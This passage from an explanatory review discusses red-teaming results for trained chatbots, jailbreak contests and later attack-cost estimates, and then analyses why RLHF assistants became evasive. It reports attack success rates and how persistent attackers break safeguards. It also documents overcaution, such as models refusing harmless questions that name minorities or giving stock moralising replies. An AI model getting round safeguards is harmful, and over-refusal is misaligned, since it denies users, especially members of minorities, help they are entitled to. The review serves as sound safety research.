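Oesterling and colleagues propose that developers add the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. An objection then counts if it follows a pattern within a group, so isolated mistakes have less influence. Someone still has to decide which groups to consider and whether each rule reflects a value or a misunderstanding. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably separate sincere differences of belief from errors by raters or flaws in the task. They published each rater's labels and demographic details so that other researchers can compare ways of combining the labels.

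The 2022 datasets offer limited scope for measuring how far raters agreed about harm. Anthropic's workers usually gave only one judgement per pair of replies, and its anonymous data do not link judgements to workers' backgrounds. When two workers made opposite choices about similar replies, nobody could later tell whether one had been careless or the two had different ideas of harm.

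## Testing whether the trained models were harder to attack

The laboratories collected these labels to make their models harder to attack, and each then checked whether it had succeeded. Anthropic and DeepMind had people attack the trained models, while Meta replayed old attacks against new versions of its chatbot. All three found that at least some of their safety measures worked.

### Anthropic's twelve models

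Anthropic built four kinds of assistant at each of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The plain model, which served as the baseline, was given one sample conversation, just enough to make it reply like an assistant. The prompted model learned from 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. The third kind was the prompted model with rejection sampling, and the fourth was the prompted model after RLHF. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random, without telling them which kind they had.

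Ganguli and colleagues measured the results in two ways. Workers rated their attacks from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored every reply in the conversation. The researchers kept the lowest of the model's scores, so one bad reply was enough to give the whole conversation a bad result. Using the average instead made little difference.

| Kind of assistant | Attackers' own ratings | Preference-model score |
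|---|---|---|
| Plain | Baseline | Baseline |
| Prompted | No visible difference from plain | Little difference, and slightly worse than plain at 52 billion parameters |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Best overall, with no trend by size |
| RLHF | No clear trend by size | Better with size, equal to rejection sampling at 52 billion |

The researchers were surprised that prompting failed, because the same sample conversations had made Anthropic's models less toxic in earlier work. They suggest that the earlier test was too easy because it used a fixed list of text openings, whereas a crowdworker can keep pushing after a polite answer. In 2020, training Meta's chatbot on civil conversations had likewise made it more polite in small talk but no safer under provocation.

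Rejection sampling did best on both measures, though partly because its replies tended to be evasive. Rejection sampling and RLHF both lowered the average harmfulness of the replies, but many individual conversations still scored very badly.

Attack success also varied by topic. Requests for advice on violence succeeded more often than attempts to get offensive language. Among the five most common topics, workers did best with non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating. Ganguli and colleagues think this may be because such attacks are subtler.

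### The problem of a circular score

Larger RLHF models were harder to attack by one of the two measures but not by the other. The measure that shows an improvement is less independent, because it uses scores from the same preference model that supplied the rewards in RLHF. A good score shows that the training worked as designed, but it does not show that people would find the replies less harmful. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that RLHF models should do well on this measure by design.

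Rejection sampling has the same problem. Suppose the preference model's scores were unrelated to harm and varied randomly along a bell curve. The best of 16 replies would still score about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and the second best about 1.3. Workers saw only those two, so the assistant would look much safer by these scores even if selection hadn't made its replies any less harmful.

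The trend by size is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic trained each RLHF assistant against a preference model of the same size. If it graded every conversation with the largest preference model, then only the largest assistant had trained against the model that graded it. The smaller assistants had trained against smaller preference models, which would have made different mistakes. Scores could therefore rise with size even if all three assistants were equally harmful.

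Bai and colleagues had already used a second preference model to detect when the first overrated responses, and found that larger preference models were less prone to this. A second preference model therefore gives fairer scores than the first, but if both were trained on the same workers' judgments, they may reproduce the same mistakes.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare replies from different models, and found that assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to attack than those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Because people judged the replies, this is better evidence that the harmlessness data worked than automated scores would be.

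The finding about rejection sampling is also fairly secure, since the attackers' ratings support it. The claim that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger is weaker because it rests only on the preference model's score. The attackers' ratings don't disprove that claim, because reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, and such noisy ratings could hide a modest trend.

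### Allowing for the attackers' skill

Random assignment should give each model a similar mix of attackers. However, about 50 people wrote most of Anthropic's attacks, so a few very skilful ones could still distort the comparison. Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a statistical model of roughly this form:

result = effect of the assistant's type and size + worker's baseline + a × harmfulness of the plan + b × platform + random error

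The researchers still found the same pattern of results after allowing for how successful each worker usually was, how harmful the worker's plan was, and whether the platform was MTurk or Upwork. They measured the plan's harmfulness by the preference model's score for the short description that the worker typed before attacking.

This check accounts for fixed differences between workers. It accounts less reliably for their attack plans, because the preference model was trained to score an assistant's replies, not workers' descriptions of their attacks. It also gives each worker a fixed baseline, although attackers improve with practice.

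In Meta's BAD conversations, Xu and colleagues found that each further message raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%. At that rate, the odds would rise about fivefold from the bot's first reply to its last, 12 messages later. They believe workers were learning the particular bot's weaknesses. Each completed task also raised the odds by about 4%, and workers who came back for more tasks had been better than average at drawing out unsafe replies from the start.

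Anthropic's shorter conversations gave its attackers less time to learn how a particular assistant behaved. All 12 models might have done worse against people who had longer to study them.

### Sparrow under attack

DeepMind asked participants to trick the finished Sparrow into breaking its rules, and they succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often.

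That is a large improvement, and DeepMind measured it with live attackers who could respond to whatever Sparrow wrote. But the two figures cannot show which change to the original model was responsible, because DeepMind had added preference models, the rule model, training on good conversations, reinforcement learning on stored attacks, and a final choice among eight replies.

Sparrow's improvement also varied by rule. Training brought no improvement on five rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice, so Sparrow must have improved on some others by more than it did overall. The overall rate also depends on which rules the participants attacked, so Sparrow would have scored better if they had spent more time on the rules where training had helped.

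An 8% failure rate is also less reassuring if the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. At the original model's rate of about 24%, the chance would be 94%.

### Meta's fixed test

Meta tested its safety measures on the 180 adversarial conversations it had used to compare the Reddit-only and civil-trained chatbots. It had kept these conversations out of training. Each version of the chatbot wrote the next reply, and three people judged the reply on the scale from the BAD task.

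| Version of the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot | Acceptable replies | Replies most people would call unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| Trained to change the subject, without a filter | 75.6% | 7.8% |
| Filter using the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 8.4% |
| Filter using Meta's newer classifier, trained without BAD | 87.2% | 3.3% |
| Filter using the classifier trained on BAD | 94.4% | 0.6% |
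| BAD filter plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 0.6% |

Much of the improvement came before Meta used any BAD data. The newer classifier was trained on the same kinds of older data as the 2019 one, but it was larger and had better pretraining. Adding the BAD conversations raised the share of acceptable replies from 87.2% (157 of 180) to 94.4% (170 of 180). With only 180 replies, the true figure for the BAD filter could plausibly be from 90% to 97%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

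In the fixed test, every version faced the same attacks, so differences in the attackers' skill could not affect the comparison. But the attackers had written their messages to provoke other chatbots, and they might have found gaps in the BAD filter if they had been able to talk to it and adapt. The filter had also been trained on attacks from the same campaign.

Xu and colleagues used human judges partly to avoid the circularity in Anthropic's score. They point out that a filtered chatbot "will appear to be perfect" if its own classifier grades it. Using a different classifier does not fully solve the problem, because the result then depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are.

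Their own results show that an automatic score can make a chatbot look much safer than people judge it to be. They trained one chatbot from scratch to change the subject whenever a classifier would have flagged a problem. When it replied to Reddit discussions, the 2019 classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies, compared with 10.0% for the chatbot without safety measures, but it had changed the subject in 97.2% of those replies. On the 180 adversarial conversations, people found only 68.3% of its replies acceptable, though part of the gap comes from those conversations being harder.

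### Why the results cannot be ranked

The best-known figures from these tests are DeepMind's 8%, Meta's 94.4% and Anthropic's self-reported success rate of about 35%. These figures do not support ranking Meta's system as the safest and Anthropic's as the most dangerous, even though they can easily be read as failure rates of 8%, 5.6% and 35%.

| | DeepMind: 8% | Meta: 94.4% | Anthropic: about 35% |
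|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Attempts in which Sparrow broke a rule | Single replies that people found acceptable | Whole attacks that succeeded |
| Who judged | Study participants | Three people who judged each reply | The attacker |
| What counted as harm | A breach of a written rule | The judges' own view of what was unsafe | Whatever the attacker considered bad |
| Could attackers adapt to the model? | Yes | No | Yes |
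| Which models | The finished Sparrow | The chatbot with the BAD filter | All 12 models together |

Counting failures per conversation instead of per reply can by itself make the rate much higher. Meta's filtered chatbot gave an unacceptable reply in 5.6% of cases. If that rate applied independently to all seven bot replies in a BAD conversation, about 33% of conversations would contain at least one unacceptable reply, which is close to Anthropic's 35%.

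Anthropic's average is also a poor measure of how hard its trained models were to attack. About 70% of the attacks in that average were against plain or prompted models, and only 10% were against models with rejection sampling. If Anthropic had sent more of its workers to the rejection-sampling models, the average would have been lower even though no model was any safer.

Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the definition of harm. The advice about chilli powder, for example, would probably count as a success for an attacker in Anthropic's study, but not for a DeepMind participant testing the rule against stereotypes.

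With Sparrow, DeepMind reduced the violation rate by about two thirds, and Meta reduced its chatbot's unacceptable replies from 45.0% to 5.6%. These reductions should not be ranked against each other, because Sparrow was tested on new attacks and Meta's chatbot on old ones. Each figure is therefore useful mainly for comparisons within the same test.

### Human attackers in 2025 and 2026

Later tests have used far more attackers, many with security experience. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break their policies. The models were acting as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

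Even at that rate, the attackers got every model to misbehave in every way the contest tested. The researchers also tested a selection of the attacks systematically. They produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one attempt at each, depending on the model, and nearly all of them within ten attempts on most models. The attacks also worked on two models outside the contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

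Layered defences can slow human attackers considerably. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest run by two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box. About 98% of the 217 active players completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had defences at several steps. More players succeeded at making a model produce forbidden output (82.5%) than at extracting protected information (74.6%). These percentages count players who eventually succeeded and do not measure how many attempts each person needed.

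By 2026 developers differed greatly in how hard their models were to attack. The safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Cost is a helpful measure because, unlike a single success rate, it accounts for the attacker's persistence.

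Human attackers are also no longer always the hardest test. OpenAI's automated attacker beat human-written attacks on one set of tasks, though *GPT-Red* cautions that this does not make it better than people in general. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones, which suggests that the later models were harder to attack. The attacker still had some success against every model it trained on.

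The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and uses attacks from its public contests in its benchmarks. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figure for Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%.

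The difference between 1.4% and 5.7% matters more when attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 to have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards, compared with about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, as Meta's crowdworkers did. But a developer can notice repeated attempts and block the account.

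## Why the trained models became evasive, and the remedies tried

An assistant that refused every request would pass all of these attack tests, and some of Anthropic's RLHF models moved considerably toward this extreme. They gave evasive replies, which avoid a request without engaging with it or explaining why, even to harmless requests. Researchers now call refusing or dodging an acceptable request over-refusal.

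### How the evasive models behaved

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their RLHF models gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question. The models would advise users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. This greatly limited the models' usefulness.

Many of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022). They reported that their earlier assistant had often refused controversial questions. Once a user had sent an objectionable message, it could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

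In published samples from a newer model trained on the same human harmlessness comparisons, the model refused the questions that named a group of people and answered the ones about objects or the user's own troubles. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, it replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". It also declined to discuss the best career path for a woman. It gave a full answer about plastic straws, suggested exercise and seeing a doctor to a user with depression, and told a user with a violent husband to call a helpline.

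A refusal without a reason does no direct harm, but the user can't tell whether the question was unacceptable or the model misunderstood it. Evasiveness also hindered further safety work. Anthropic hoped to attack and retrain its models automatically on a much larger scale, and expected that doing this with an evasive model would produce an assistant that refused to help.

### Meta's deliberate evasion

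Meta had deliberately made its chatbots evasive by having them change the subject or give a fixed apology. The apology began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for sharing.

Xu and colleagues tested whether these replies made a chatbot dull by showing crowdworkers pairs of ordinary conversations, each with a different version, and asking which version they would rather talk to for a long time. Crowdworkers preferred the version without safety measures to the one that had learned the fixed apology by 60% to 40%, a statistically significant difference. They preferred it to the version that had learned to change the subject by only 54% to 46%, which could be due to chance.

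Xu and colleagues concluded that changes of subject are more engaging than bland apologies, because they can start a new conversation. The test is weak evidence for this. It did not compare the two versions with each other, and the subject-changing version changed the subject in 0.0% of its replies in the conversations that the raters saw, so they were judging a chatbot that had hardly been evasive.

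A filter for sensitive topics such as politics and religion gives a better idea of the drawbacks of frequent evasion. A chatbot with this filter changed the subject in 8.0% of replies and lost to the ordinary version by 63% to 37%. But a chatbot with both this filter and a safety filter changed the subject just as often and tied with the ordinary version. Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

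Evasion may have advantages when a user is abusive. Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Paranjape and colleagues, which found that avoiding an offensive remark, combined with a prompt that used the person's name, was the most effective way to stop people from offending again. It worked better than confronting them or asking why they had said it.

Changing the subject can also look absurd. After a user said that women belong in the home, one of Meta's bots proposed talking about Piccadilly Circus. This matters less for a bot that makes small talk, where almost any topic will do, than for Anthropic's assistant, whose users wanted answers to their questions.

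### Three explanations

Anthropic's researchers offered three explanations for their models' evasiveness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues attribute it mainly to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. Anthropic had asked the workers only about harm, so a curt refusal would have had an advantage over a thoughtful answer with one questionable sentence.

Two measurements from December fit this explanation. For a new set of comparison tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful reply when two replies were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness score of the model trained on human comparisons fell during the later stages of RLHF. Meanwhile, its replies became steadily less harmful according to a language model trained to predict attackers' ratings from 0 to 4. This second model scored 256 replies to each of 64 selected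 attack prompts.

The researchers suspected that the model was becoming more evasive, which is probably right if its replies were becoming less harmful while people liked them less. In that case, the preference model, which had learned from the earlier judgements, must have been giving evasive replies high scores. However, the automatic score may be inaccurate because it imitates the ratings of the attackers, who had different standards.

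Bai and colleagues had given a different explanation in April. Their red-teaming workers chose the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from there, so the data mainly taught the models what to avoid. After the first exchange, the models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like. Each conversation had about four comparisons, so roughly three quarters of all comparisons came after a worker had already chosen a worse reply.

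The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", their term for an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Their explanation for the evasiveness is plausible, but they inferred it from how they collected the data and did not test it. *Constitutional AI* mentions it only in a footnote, as another possible cause.

In the April paper, Bai and colleagues also attribute the evasiveness to the training itself, which had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness lagged behind. They compared the preference model's scores for the assistant's replies with those for the replies in the human comparisons. On attack prompts, the assistant scored near the top of the range. On ordinary requests, its scores were unremarkable, so it probably still had room to improve. They expected such an assistant to be very hard to attack but not very helpful.

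Refusing is also easier to learn than helping. A model can score well on an attack by recognising it and producing one stock sentence, whereas every ordinary question needs its own answer. Another experiment in the April paper shows that attacks were easy to recognise. A detector used the language model's internal activations to measure how far a prompt was from ordinary requests for help. With only ten attack prompts as examples, it reached an AUC of about 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5.

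The detector could easily tell the two sets of prompts apart, because workers had written them for different purposes and their subjects barely overlapped. A model could sort most of the prompts by subject alone. If it did, it would also refuse innocent questions about sensitive subjects, as Anthropic's early models did.

All three explanations could be true at once. Workers may have favoured refusals partly because they had few better replies to choose from, and prolonged training would then have made refusals more frequent. No experiment separated these causes. To do that, Anthropic would have had to collect its comparisons again, changing one thing at a time, for example by keeping the attacks the same but telling workers to prefer explanations.

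### When refusing earns the higher score

An example with invented scores can show how a model might learn to refuse acceptable requests even though nobody wants it to. Suppose the model cannot tell whether a message is an attack or an ordinary request.

| | The message is an attack | The message is an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | −2 | +1 |
| The model refuses | +2 | −1 |

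If p is the probability that the message is an attack, the average scores are:

answering: −2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 3p

refusing: 2p − 1(1 − p) = 3p − 1

Refusing scores higher when 3p − 1 is greater than 1 − 3p, which is when p, the probability of an attack, is more than one third. A message with a 40% chance of being an attack is more likely to be innocent than not, but the model still scores higher by refusing.

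Of the 86,000 comparisons from Anthropic's first assistant, 49% were about harmlessness. Adding 54,000 comparisons, nearly all about helpfulness, from versions with rejection sampling reduced that share to 31%. With the invented scores, a model that could not tell attacks from ordinary requests would refuse everything when the harmlessness share was 49% and answer everything when it was 31%.

These shares are only a proxy for the mix of prompts the assistant is trained on during RLHF, which is the quantity that matters. Bai and colleagues did not publish how many of those prompts were attacks. Different scores would also change the threshold.

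Real models can usually tell an obvious attack from a request for a recipe, so the balance between attacks and ordinary requests matters most for messages on sensitive subjects. Suppose a subject comes up four times as often in attacks as in ordinary requests. If 49% of all prompts are attacks, a message on this subject has about a 79% chance of being an attack. If 31% are attacks, the chance is still about 64%, well above the threshold. The share of attacks would have to fall to about 11% before answering such messages scored as well as refusing them. Adding ordinary requests can therefore correct a general tendency to refuse and still leave the model evasive about particular subjects.

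Similar reasoning may explain why the assistant stayed evasive after an objectionable message. Anthropic collected attacks and requests for help in separate conversations, so an objectionable message in the data was a strong sign that more would follow. A model that had learned this pattern would treat the rest of the conversation as an attack, even if the user had moved on to something harmless. Anthropic did not test this explanation.

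Xu and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of balance directly by varying how often a chatbot was trained to give its fixed apology. At the lowest weight they tried, 0.1, the chatbot apologised in 17.1% of its replies to Reddit discussions, compared with 57.0% at a weight of 0.5 and 83.4% at 1.0. Over the same range, the share of replies that an automatic classifier flagged as offensive fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. The apology remained rare in friendly small talk, rising from 0.2% to 2.3%, so the chatbot had learned to distinguish between the two settings.

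However, the balance of prompts cannot fully explain why Anthropic's models were evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues trained every model on the same RLHF prompts, about 53% of which were attacks. The model trained on human harmlessness comparisons was evasive, but another model, whose harmlessness comparisons came from a language model following written principles, was "virtually never evasive".

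This is the closest Anthropic came to separating the explanations, and it suggests that the comparisons mattered more than the mix of prompts. It does not show what was wrong with the human comparisons, because the new ones differed in who judged the replies, what instructions the judges followed and which replies they had to choose from. The two models also started reinforcement learning from different points, since one had first been trained on rewritten, less harmful replies.

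### What an audit found in the comparisons

Anthropic had published its comparisons in HH-RLHF, so outside researchers could search the data for the cause of the evasiveness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined which responses the workers had preferred. By then, developers had trained more than 200 models on the dataset.

The researchers first read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories. They then took a random 10% of the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and categorized the reply that workers had chosen as less harmful in each, accepting the workers' own ideas of harm.

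| Label | What the preferred reply did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the problem and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Failed to work, for example by misunderstanding the user, repeating the question or producing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Helped with the attack or expressed a harmful opinion, but less badly than the alternative | 43.7% |

In one acceptable reply, after a user called old people a burden, the assistant said this sounded unfair and offered to talk about it. In an unhelpful reply, it answered a request for a list of perverse words with only a placeholder where a word should have been. In a harmful reply, it recommended websites to a user who wanted to employ someone illegally.

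Among the preferred replies that were not harmful, failures outnumbered acceptable replies by almost four to one. Training on this data would have given a model many more examples of replies that were safe only because they were incompetent than of good refusals. The share of explained refusals must have been below 11.8%, because the acceptable category also included unexplained refusals.

These figures support the view that the training data rarely included an excellent answer to a harmful request, but they are weaker evidence that the workers liked evasion. When a nonsensical reply beats a harmful one, the comparison shows only that nonsense is less harmful. The researchers did not report a count of the pairs that offered both an evasive reply and a thoughtful explanation, which would be needed to tell whether workers preferred evasion.

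The labels are also somewhat subjective. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, usually with only one label each. When they relabelled 400 conversations, the overall share of each label hardly changed, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate, with a chance-corrected score of 0.50. They disagreed, for example, about whether a mildly critical remark on the Black Lives Matter movement was harmful or acceptable.

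The attacks varied widely in seriousness. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while others asked whether time flows only forwards or what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset gives every comparison the same weight and does not record how serious the harm was. A model could therefore learn to be as cautious about a silly question as about one involving violent crime.

Harmlessness comparisons can contain better replies. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled 58 harmlessness examples from an earlier set that Anthropic's researchers had written to test models, and found 62% of the preferred replies acceptable. However, that set is tiny, and careful authors can write a good answer to every question, while Anthropic's crowdworkers could only choose from the replies an early assistant gave them.

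### Testing the effect on new models

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older language models on the data: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose models without extensive safety training so that any new caution would come from HH-RLHF. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate preference model.

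Each model had three versions. One was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

To measure over-refusal, the researchers used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. Many of the safe prompts look dangerous. The researchers generated 25 replies to each prompt and counted those containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals.

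| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
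| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Models trained without the harmlessness comparisons refused almost nothing, so the comparisons clearly caused the refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts. All three models trained with them refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, so they had learned something about harm, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts.

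Many of these refusals probably reflected confusion. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset used the word "sorry" in 20% of its replies, compared with 0.1% for the one trained only on helpfulness. The full-dataset model sometimes apologized for not understanding the question, which the researchers attribute to the many preferred replies in which Anthropic's assistant had failed to understand. Their count did not distinguish these apologies from deliberate refusals.

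The experiment shows that the data can produce over-refusal in models trained without Anthropic's version of RLHF. But these models were small and were first trained to imitate the preferred replies, including the bad ones. Anthropic's assistant was not trained this way, so its over-refusal rates could have been quite different.

### Which groups the models refused to discuss

The audit also found that over-refusal varied with the group mentioned in the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, producing 2,500 prompts. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

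These differences roughly follow how crowdworkers used the terms. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in attacks, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in requests for help. Because attackers had often tried to provoke insults about minorities, the models seem to have learned to treat the name of a minority as a warning sign in itself, like the sensitive subject in the worked example.

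Filtering out the examples with identity terms removed only about 4% of the training data, but it lowered the GPT-2 model's refusal rate on safe prompts containing those terms, for almost every term. This is good evidence that the models had learned to associate the terms with harm.

Filtering did not generally make the models better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. On XSTest, it reduced the GPT-2 model's refusals of safe prompts by 10.6 percentage points and its refusals of unsafe prompts by 12.1. Pythia became slightly more likely to refuse safe prompts and less likely to refuse unsafe ones. Only OPT improved, and only slightly. Chehbouni and colleagues used the filter to study the cause of the problem and did not present it as a remedy.

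Over-refusal of this kind can give members of minorities worse service when they ask about their own lives, even though the training was meant to stop the model from insulting them. The percentages for GPT-2 are not estimates for Anthropic's assistants, but the refusals that Anthropic published show a similar pattern.

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's April 2022 study. About half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and presented the loss of helpfulness as a consequence of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on this trade-off come from poor data or oversimplified goals.

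The argument is persuasive for the failures in the audit. Refusing a safe question that contains the word "Hispanic" protects nobody, so a developer can correct that mistake without giving up any safety. Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict when a user asks for instructions for killing someone, because a reply that helps the user would harm somebody else.

### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic first tried to reduce evasiveness by using a larger proportion of ordinary requests in RLHF, which Bai and colleagues say partly solved the problem. They found that changing the emphasis on helpfulness and harmlessness could make a model extremely evasive or almost always willing to engage.

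Their final April model was somewhere in between. It would not name the most beautiful person, because it had no criteria for deciding. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it first said it had no opinion, then described American law and public attitudes. It answered fully when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. The researchers picked these questions to show a range of behaviour. But for each question they generated 17 replies and published the one the preference model ranked in the middle, which makes it less likely that they showed only the best.

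When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in training preference models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. The test used preference models, so it does not directly show that larger assistants were less evasive.

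Collecting more harmlessness comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much. If a plain refusal counts as the least harmful reply, a model quickly learns to produce it and can hardly improve on it. Bai and colleagues therefore planned to ask workers to choose the best possible reply while attacking the model, and advised other developers to do the same.

They thought this would require clearer instructions, because some of their early attackers had found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding the less harmful reply.

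Developers can also avoid the confusion by having one group attack the model and another rate its responses, as DeepMind did with Sparrow. They would then have to explain to the raters what a good response to an attack should contain, since many of DeepMind's raters may not have known its rules.

Anthropic told raters to prefer thoughtful replies over evasive ones, but only when they compared finished models. The human harmlessness comparisons behind the preference model had been collected before this instruction, so it changed how Anthropic measured evasiveness but could not make the model trained on those comparisons less evasive.

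In April, the assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored far higher on harmlessness than the helpful-only assistant, but in December the gap was much smaller. Bai and colleagues believe the new instruction lowered the scores of evasive replies and raised those of the helpful-only model. They had also switched to workers from another company, Surge AI, so the instruction may not account for the whole change.

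*Constitutional AI* presents explaining refusals as the main remedy. The new assistant was still supposed to reject unethical requests, but it had to engage with the user and give its reasons. When the researchers asked it the question about prisons, it described racial bias in arrests, charges and sentences. When they asked about careers for women, it recommended work the person felt passionate about and named several fields.

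The evidence that this assistant was almost never evasive comes from the researchers' reading of its replies, and they did not publish a rate of evasion. The crowdworker comparisons also favoured it, because the instructions told people to prefer the quality its developers had trained it to show. Even so, the published replies differ so much from the earlier refusals that the improvement is hard to doubt.

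Too much training in giving explanations made the assistant harsh towards users or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether Asians can be trusted, it condemned the stereotype at length, then returned to its earlier habit of suggesting therapy and advised the user to become "an equal opportunity employer".

Like the earlier models, the assistant had learned to overuse a kind of reply that scored well in response to attacks. The researchers responded by rewriting some of the principles that guided the comparisons. In one, they told the language model to avoid choosing replies that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Again judging from reading the assistant's replies, they thought this improved its behaviour.

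### From refusals to safe completions

Over-refusal persisted after 2022. When OpenAI presented a safety method for its reasoning model o1, it acknowledged that modern language models still "overrefuse benign queries" despite extensive safety training. The models also still complied with some malicious requests, so developers could not solve both problems just by making them more or less cautious.

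In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach, which it had introduced with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that ChatGPT's models had traditionally been trained to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. That training worked well against openly malicious requests but poorly when the intent was unclear.

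OpenAI's announcement *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing a celebration, doing a school project or trying to build explosives. A model that can only answer fully or refuse will either fail users with innocent purposes or help someone building explosives.

Safe completion shifts attention from the user's intent to the content of the reply. The goal is for the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. Yuan and colleagues point out that in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, a model can often answer safely at a general level, although more detail might help someone cause harm.

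The invented scores from earlier show why a third option is useful. Suppose a general answer earns +1 if the message is an attack, because it gives the attacker little, and +0.5 if the message is an ordinary request, because it helps a little. Its average score is 0.5 + 0.5p, which is higher than a full answer's when p is more than one seventh and higher than a refusal's when p is less than three fifths. Between those values, the model can give a general answer instead of switching abruptly from full help to none. When p is one third, for example, full answers and refusals both average 0, while the general answer averages 0.67.

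OpenAI reports that safe completion made models both safer and more helpful than refusal-based training did, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. This agrees with the audit's argument that a developer can often reduce over-refusal without giving up safety. Safe completion also goes further than Anthropic's explained refusals, since a user with an innocent purpose gets part of the answer and a reason for not getting the rest.

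The approach still depends on developers judging harm well, because they have to decide how much detail about fireworks or viruses is safe to give a stranger.

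## Replacing paid attackers and raters with the public and with language models

Paid crowdworkers were expensive, and their harmlessness comparisons had helped make some of Anthropic's models evasive. By the end of 2022, all three laboratories had tried alternatives. Meta turned to the public for attacks and labels, DeepMind used a language model to write attacks, and Anthropic used one to compare replies.

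### Feedback from the public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022 partly to collect training data. Shuster and colleagues argued that paid data collection could not grow large enough, and that crowdworkers' conversations follow the instructions they are given and may not reflect what ordinary users want. Visitors agreed to let Meta publish their conversations with identifying details removed, but could untick a box to keep a conversation private. They could rate any message with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they chose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

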